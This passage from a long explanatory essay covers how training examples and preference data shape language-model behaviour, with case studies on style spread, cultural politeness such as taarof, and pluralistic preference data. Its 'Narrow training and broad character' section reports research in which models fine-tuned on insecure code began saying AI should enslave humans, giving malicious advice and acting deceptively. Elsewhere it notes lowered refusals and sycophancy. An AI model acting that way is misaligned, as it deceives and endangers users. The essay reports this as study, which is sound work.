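Examples can spread too far in the same way. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it trained the model on conversations that showed this behaviour. The model then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was sensible by itself, but every request in the set was unclear, so the model could learn "always ask" just as well as "ask when the request is unclear". Similarly, training a model on condolence notes without including ordinary requests could teach it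 to offer sympathy to everyone.

To catch such patterns before training, the team has a language model read batches of examples and list what keeps recurring. It merges the lists, then counts how often each pattern appears in a larger sample. In one count, more than a fifth of the examples contained emotional validation. Filtering these out and retraining the model reduced the share of its replies that opened with validation from 26% to 20%. The retrained model endorsed users' delusions just as often as before, although the team had suspected that the validation was the cause.

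### A joke that got loose

The clearest case of a style spreading comes from ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had trained them for an optional "Nerdy" personality, with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

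ChatGPT used the Nerdy personality in 2.5% of its answers, but those answers contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. To check whether the habit was confined to that personality, OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower level without the instructions.

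Later training can make this worse. If a developer uses a model's answers as examples for the next round of training, the model trained on them can learn to copy any mentions of goblins. OpenAI found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but used the words more than its predecessor did.

A habit of ending every paragraph on a wistful note would spread as easily as a word like "goblin", but it would be harder to notice because it is harder to count. The comparison with and without the instructions works for any style that a developer can measure, but someone has to think of making it before users complain.

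A general taste can also interfere with a particular request. *Position* (2025) argues that rewarding image generators for what most people find beautiful can override instructions to make something else. It notes that a popular reward model gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical AI images in a highly polished style can score 10 to 15. Scores for different pictures may not be strictly comparable, just as scores for a eulogy and a limerick aren't. But a reward model that scores *The Scream* this low is unlikely to help an artist who wants an ugly, frightening picture.

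### Traits that come along with others

Training a model for one quality can unintentionally change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of answers from existing preference data in which only one answer showed a given trait, such as creativity, humour or discretion. They used these pairs to train eight open models towards each of 15 traits, and also instructed the models to show the trait.

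On average, training for each trait made the models more validating. Models trained for humour were more likely to claim that they had a body. Training for creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests more than training for deception or violence did. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

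The cause of the creativity result is uncertain. Many of the creative answers in the data may have played along with odd requests, so the models may have learned to play along. The labels were also rough. People who checked samples of the data confirmed the creativity label 73% of the time and the empathy label only 38% of the time. Either way, the practical lesson for developers is that examples chosen for one quality always bring other qualities with them.

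A trait's description tells us almost nothing about how training on that trait will affect other behaviours. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 49 behaviours from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured how each affected 66 behaviours. The similarity between two behaviours' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one affected the other.

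Comparing the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, predicted the effects much better. The researchers recorded activations for answers that followed each behaviour and answers that went against it. The similarity between these patterns had a correlation of 0.45 with the effects, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. Even comparing the text of example answers predicted the effects considerably better than comparing the descriptions. As in Spangher's study of written criteria, the examples contained something that the descriptions left out. But a correlation of 0.45 still misses most of what happens, so developers can use such predictions to choose what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

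### Narrow training and broad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found a more alarming case of training carrying over to new situations. They fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

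The control experiments suggest why. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The educational code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer implied bad intentions. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi in an interview that his leading explanation is that fine-tuning can change which character the model takes itself to be playing. A model that learns to sabotage its users' code may have learned to play someone who would do that, and such a person would probably give bad advice too.

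*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly. It also found that models can learn the bad behaviour narrowly, but that the general version is more stable and efficient. Training may therefore favour a broad change even when the developer wants a narrow one.

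In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that several models also became broadly misaligned after training on expressions of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which had no obviously harmful content. Further experiments indicated that the unpopularity of the preferences was the cause. A model may connect unusual taste with a generally contrary character.

A developer who trains a model on the choices of a critic who dislikes what everybody else enjoys should check the model's general behaviour as well as its prose. The evidence doesn't show that developers must avoid such critics, because it comes from a summer fellowship research note in which the models learned to state preferences rather than to write well.

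### A test plan

Suppose a developer has several thousand condolence notes, with comparisons between them, and wants to know what a model learns from them. The following plan would take a small team a few weeks.

1. **Write down the intended reach before training.** The developer should list tasks where the model ought to become more tactful, and tasks where its answers ought to stay as they are. The second list needs requests that only look relevant, as in Stephan's study. A funeral director who asks for an invoice template doesn't need condolences.

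2. **Write tests at each distance.** The table gives some examples. People who didn't help to write the training data should write these, and at least one whole kind of task should stay out of training and out of sight until the end.

| Distance | Test | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| New item | A note to a man whose brother died in prison | Repeats a phrase from the training notes |
| New kind of task | A letter to an applicant who didn't get the job | Is so gentle that the applicant can't tell |
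| New role | Tell a client that a bereaved colleague's report will be late | Reveals why she is away |
| No change wanted | An invoice template for a funeral director | Opens with sympathy |

3. **Train several versions from the same starting model.** One should train on the notes alone and one on the notes with reasons, which would test whether the findings on ethical conduct apply to tact. A third should train on the same amount of ordinary text, because Shi and colleagues found that even unchanged replies can alter a model. Each version needs two or three training runs, since results vary.

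4. **Have people compare the answers blind.** They should compare each version's answers with the starting model's, and some of them should have been in the recipient's position. An AI judge can take over part of the work only where it agrees with people on that particular kind of task. Given how poorly such judges did on WritingPreferenceBench, agreement on condolence notes is no reason to trust them with rejection letters.

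5. **Calculate how much carried over.** If people prefer the trained model's condolence notes 70% of the time and its rejection letters 58% of the time, the gains over an even split are 20 and 8 points, so 40% of the improvement carried over. The number of comparisons matters a good deal here. With 200 independent comparisons, the 95% interval around 58% runs from about 51% to 65%. With 100, it runs from about 48% to 68%, and the developer can't rule out that nothing carried over.

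6. **Continue the conversation.** Some faults can't appear in a single reply, such as changing one's mind whenever the user objects. Google DeepMind used a second model that tried over five turns to make the first one violate a trait, and decided before each turn whether to press harder or change its approach. People should write some of these conversations too, including ones where the user's objection is right.

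7. **Look for changes nobody wanted.** The developer should rerun the ordinary tests of accuracy and of refusals, and ask general questions about the model's opinions and intentions. Someone should also count the most common words and openings in answers to unrelated requests, before and after training. If the tactful style is optional, the counts should cover answers with it switched on and with it switched off.

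8. **Repair the data and test again with new items.** If the funeral director gets condolences, the training set needs ordinary requests with ordinary answers. If the model is tactful in chat and indiscreet by email, it needs examples in which it acts. Once the developer has used a failed test to choose new training data, that test belongs to the training set for practical purposes, and somebody has to write another.

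9. **Run the tests once more after any later training.** In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's, much of what the documents had taught was gone after the model had trained on mathematics and code.

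## When judges, users and system lack a shared background

People who judge whether a condolence note is tactful rely on a background they seldom mention, such as what colleagues owe each other after a death. Examples can teach tact because teacher and learner share much of that background and so group cases in the same way. A human apprentice who reads twenty notes that mention the weather therefore knows to ignore the weather.

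Raters and users may come from different cultures, or raters may want opposite things from the same reply. A robot lacks the bodily experience that people rely on to understand "gently". A model may also have learned a concept that matches "tactful" only in the cases its developers tried.

### Taarof

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying. The offer is part of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, at first decline things they would like, and play down compliments. A visitor who thanks the driver warmly and leaves without paying has been polite by the standards of many other countries, but has misread the offer.

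The obvious rule, "refuse the first offer", has exceptions. If an employee brings a traditional drink from her culture to a meeting and offers the chief executive some, refusing could seem disrespectful. Iranians learn when to refuse and when to accept over years of living among people who react to mistakes, so taarof is a good example of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 450 short scenarios of this kind. In most, the right reply follows taarof, and in the rest taarof would be out of place. The model plays one of the people and writes a reply, and GPT-4 checks it against a description of the expected behaviour. GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. The team also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people, including heritage speakers, who typically learned Persian from their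 families outside Iran.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five AI models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. One non-Iranian, playing a guest whose host said "I won't take no for an answer", replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Raters who reacted this way would often mark the expected reply as the worse one. A general politeness rubric wouldn't help either. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of one model's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only about 42% of the replies met Iranian expectations.

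The models had learned more about taarof than these scores suggest. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and improved the other four models' scores too. Stating in the English prompts that the scene was in Iran made almost no difference to the larger models' scores.

Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to a small Llama model. Twelve examples in the prompt raised its accuracy where taarof was expected from 37.2% to 57.6%. Fine-tuning on good replies raised it to 59.0%, and direct preference optimisation, which also trains the model away from unsuitable replies, raised it to 79.5%. This larger gain makes sense if the main obstacle is the model's habit of accepting offers graciously. But GPT-4 both wrote some of the training pairs and judged the results, and the test had only 105 scenarios. The models date from 2024, and each wrote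 a single reply, whereas real taarof can go back and forth several times.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a test of one ritual is too narrow to measure how well a model knows a culture. It is also unclear how much taarof people want from an assistant that speaks for itself. *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that people relax some expectations with machines, such as returning favours, and that this varies between cultures. The taarof scores are more relevant when a model drafts a message for someone to send to an Iranian host.

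### Politeness in other languages

Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could choose the right one from a description of the people and the setting. Most models were too formal far more often than too familiar, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. The researchers suspect this is because the Bangla text in training is mostly formal. A man who suddenly calls his brother *apni* will probably seem cold or sarcastic, so formality is not always a safe default.

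In 157 of the 590 scenarios, native speakers accepted two of the three words. Of the six models whose word probabilities the researchers could read, five typically put nearly all the probability on one word in these scenarios, just as they did when only one was right. Test designers can easily overlook this fault. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Japanese manners that leaves out questions with annotator agreement below 0.6, which are the ones a model ought to be unsure about.

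Some of what politeness requires is explicit enough for a program to check. Korean speakers, for example, mark levels of politeness with verb endings. *LoCar* (2026) reports that AI judges often confused two neighbouring levels. Adding a simple check of the endings raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94, though somebody still has to decide which level the situation calls for.

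Training a model on more text in a language may not teach it to judge whether people are following local customs. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested a small Llama model and Dorna2, a version with extra training on Persian text, on whether people in short scenes had followed Persian tradition. In one scene, an elderly aunt enters and everyone younger stands up. In the matching scene, they break the custom by greeting her warmly from their seats. Dorna2 recognised more of the correct scenes than the original model (91% against 63%) but far fewer of the violations (30% against 73%). The researchers suggest that Persian writing mostly mentions customs with approval, so the model learned to accept anything that sounded traditional. They wrote all the questions themselves, and nobody independent checked the answers.

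### When the answers on offer are too alike

Most Iranians would recognise the rules of taarof, but people in the same country want different answers to many requests. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, showed how much a model's ranking depends on who rates it. Chen and colleagues used this dataset to compare people's stated priorities with their scores. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and all spoke English. Among 21 models, one Mistral model ranked seven places higher for participants in Africa than overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower for those in Asia.

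The team then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the American sample, the population as a whole did at least as well when 100 white people chose as when a representative 100 did, but non-white people did worse, which shows that an average can hide a minority's loss. No model could satisfy most people, since even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it competed with just three others.

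In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the usual way of collecting comparisons conceals many such differences. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between prepared answers to everyday requests. The answers reflected different values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, where only 41% of people fell. Each person's position came from about fourteen choices across the two scales, so some of the spread is chance, but the models were still strikingly uniform.

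This uniformity matters because raters can't reveal a preference for something they never see. If two replies are equally warm, a rater's choice between them can't show whether the rater likes warmth. When models wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

To test whether varied answers help training, the researchers had an AI judge choose the preferred answers to PRISM's requests according to particular values. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 systems, barely moved towards those values. Models trained on deliberately varied answers from a single system beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge also scored the results, so they show that a model can learn the values from such data, but not that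 people would prefer the resulting model.

The researchers then used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so a developer can tell real disagreement from differences in what people asked. Asking for diverse values may have a drawback, though. Movva and colleagues found that raters in this dataset disliked answers emphasising sustainability, which a model might well bring up when told to vary its values.

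### A reply that suits nobody

Even with varied answers, a developer who pools everyone's choices can lose what they reveal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and that the wrong sort of comfort upsets people more than the right sort helps them. With invented scores, four replies might compare like this:

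| Reply | Religious group | Secular group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May your faith give you strength. | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| There's no reason behind a loss like this, but grief does ease with time. | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Both of these sentences | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| I'm sorry for your loss. Please take care of yourself. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last reply has the best average, although each group would much prefer a different one. It also wins when the two groups' comparisons are pooled. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the religious group would choose the first reply over the last 88% of the time and the secular group 5% of the time, so the last reply would win about 54% of these comparisons. It would beat the second reply by the same margin. A policy trained on these choices would send everyone the last reply, which is two sentences long and gives neither group much comfort.

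If 70% of the raters were religious, the first reply would average 0.5 and win. The secular users would then get the reply they like least.

### Different weights for different communities

A developer who has recorded where each judgement came from can avoid this by modelling the groups' tastes separately. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, assume that communities notice much the same qualities in a comment but give them different weights. They chose 19 attributes, nine of them matters of style and manner, such as formality, humour and empathy, and ten of them values, such as tradition and achievement. Their method has four steps:

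1. A large language model rewrites Reddit comments to show more or less of one attribute while keeping the message the same.
2. For each attribute, a small model learns from these versions to tell which of two comments shows more of it.
3. A preference model combines the text of a comment with the small models' findings. It learns from votes how much weight each attribute should have in that community and conversation.
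4. As training goes on, the program hides the attributes more and more often, so that the finished model can work without the small ones.

Across 45 communities, the system picked the comment with more votes 84.9% of the time. *PrefPalette* emphasises the system's lead over GPT-4o, which scored 57.9%, but GPT-4o hadn't trained on the votes. An earlier system that had trained on them reached 83.7%, so the attributes added only about one percentage point.

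Their main benefit is a readable description of what matters on each forum. Length mattered most on a forum where historians answer questions. Supportiveness mattered most on a forum for people raised by abusive parents, and directness and sarcasm mattered most on r/RoastMe, where users post photographs of themselves and invite insults. The replies r/RoastMe users ask for would be cruel on the forum for people raised by abusive parents.

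The weights show what the model relied on, not why people voted. On the historians' forum, length correlated with votes at only 0.12. On a forum of gloomy memes, the model weighted tradition most heavily, which is hard to take literally. The system was trained on comments from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023.

Members of a community differ too, so a developer might try to fit a model to each person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years later. Each participant talked with four versions of a model without knowing which was which. Guessing would give 25% in the first column.

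| Version | Gave the participant's favourite first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 22.0% | |
| Prompt with details about the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| The same, with settings learned for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the choices of a varied group of people, and the personal settings added about 1.5 points. A typical PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, so more data per person might help. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer answers, which explains part of their lead, and they were more sycophantic than the others.

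### Telling a robot how firmly to press

Anyone with hands who has wiped a table understands "press a bit more firmly." A robot has neither the hands nor the experience, and its designers can't easily say how many newtons "a bit" is. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations to set the scale and words only to choose a point on it.

Their system reduces the style of each demonstration to a single number, *z*. One network works out *z* from the demonstration, and a second learns to reproduce the movements from *z* and the robot's sensor readings. Training also pushes differences in *z* to match differences in behaviour:

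|*z*₁ − *z*₂| ≈ β × average distance between the two demonstrations

β is a constant that the system learns. If the gentlest wipe has a *z* of 0 and the firmest a *z* of 1, a wipe halfway between them should get about 0.5. People only have to label the two extremes in words. When someone asks for a change, a language model uses those two labels and the current *z* to pick a new value. Its instructions define "slightly more" as 10% to 20% of the range and "much more" as 30% to 40%, so a request to press a bit more firmly might raise *z* from 0.5 to 0.65.

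The researchers tested this method on a simulated arm that wiped a table and a real one that helped a person fold a T-shirt. It came closer to the intended style than systems that fed the words straight into the robot's controller. Those systems did about as well only when they had labels for every style in the training data. The difference was clearest with repeated requests. When asked several times to fold a bit more loosely, *TacStyle*'s robot loosened its hold step by step, while the comparison systems soon settled at much the same tightness whether asked for looser or tighter folds.

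A language model wrote the requests, so nobody knows how well the method would work with real users. Its scale measures differences in the robot's movements, and equal steps on that scale may not feel equal to the person being dressed. As Robledo and colleagues acknowledge, a single number can't represent a preference for a firm but slow wipe.

### Agreement on familiar cases

A more general worry is that a system may classify things differently from people and still agree with them in every case anyone checks, as the reward model that scored condolence notes by their length did. A model might have learned that a reply is polite if it thanks people and softens requests. It could pass most tests of politeness and still accept the free taxi ride with thanks.

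*T-FIX* (2025) provides some evidence of this pattern. Experts who reviewed a model's judgements of politeness generally agreed with it about "please" and "thank you", but agreed less about hedges such as "maybe". The model also treated "we" as a sign of solidarity in a sentence where "we" referred to an institution.

Models can also give the right reply for the wrong reason. In one taarof scenario, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying for a woman's meal, but explained that the man customarily pays. Taarof calls for the same insistence whoever makes the offer. A model that relied on the custom of men paying should do worse when the other person is a man, and GPT-4o was correct 30.9% of the time with men and 43.6% with women. Iranians may also use more taarof with women, but the expected replies in these scenarios were the same for both.

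The main reply to this worry is that a model trained on human writing has already absorbed a good share of the background. The taarof results support this, because twelve examples raised a model's accuracy by 20 points. Twelve examples can't define taarof, so the model must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that models have learned about traditional values but don't express them by default.

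This reply is persuasive for practices that people write about a lot. It is weaker for touch, and for habits so ordinary that nobody describes them. Knowing about a custom also isn't the same as recognising a breach of it, as the experiment with Dorna2 suggests. The seven small models in that study answered 77% of factual questions about Persian culture correctly, but only 55% of questions that required them to apply customs to a situation. (The two sets had different questions, so the second may just have been harder.)

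A developer can check for a mismatch the same way they would check for a confounder such as length, by using cases in which the usual signs are misleading. For tact, these could include a gracious thank-you that breaks taarof and an insult that the recipient asked for.

### Choosing a remedy

Local raters are the natural choice when a group shares a norm that outsiders don't know. They need to have lived with the norm, since even heritage speakers got only 60% of the taarof scenarios right. AI judges are a poor substitute. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) reports that Indian people with disabilities found hostile remarks about disability equally harmful in English and Hindi, while Western models rated them as less harmful in Hindi. In *PRISM-X*, even after reading a participant's conversations, simulated users picked the participant's favourite model only 40% of the time, whereas participants'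 own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

Hiring raters from the right country doesn't settle disagreements within that country. The simplest remedy for those is to ask the user. A grieving person, for example, can easily say whether faith comforts them. Participants in *PRISM-X* also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from their ratings and stated preferences than to infer what they want (74 out of 100, against 53). But asking can be tactless. A guest can't politely ask his host whether an offer of more rice is sincere, though an assistant drafting his reply can at least ask the guest how well he knows the host.

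Users can also state the context without being asked. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for translating an email that explains that an American employee is writing to a Japanese supervisor. Such facts about the situation are probably more useful than facts about a person's identity. In *PRISM-X*, prompts with only demographic details led to an average rating of 52, while prompts that also summarised the person's preferences led to 59, about the same as the generic model. The language of the prompt may matter as much as its content, as it did with taarof.

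Separate models or reward models are worth training when large groups want opposite things and their tastes are fairly stable. OpenAI already had separate reward models for ordinary users and experts when it tested ARGO. Separate training for each language may also make sense, since several reward models that did well on English writing did worse on Chinese.

The system must then work out which group a user belongs to. In the example of the grieving user, the right reply scores 2 and the wrong one −3, so guessing beats the bland reply only if the guess is right more than 60% of the time. Asking the user is safer unless the system has good evidence of which group they belong to.

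Some judgements should stay with people, particularly when a mistake would do lasting harm or the system has no access to the background. A model's confidence is a poor way to identify these cases, because the models in the Bangla study were just as confident when two answers were acceptable as when only one was. Disagreement among people who know the practice is a better sign. The model can still help by writing more than one version. For the note about Robert, it could offer one draft with a kind word about him and one without, explain when each would be suitable, and leave the choice to the colleague who knows his daughter.
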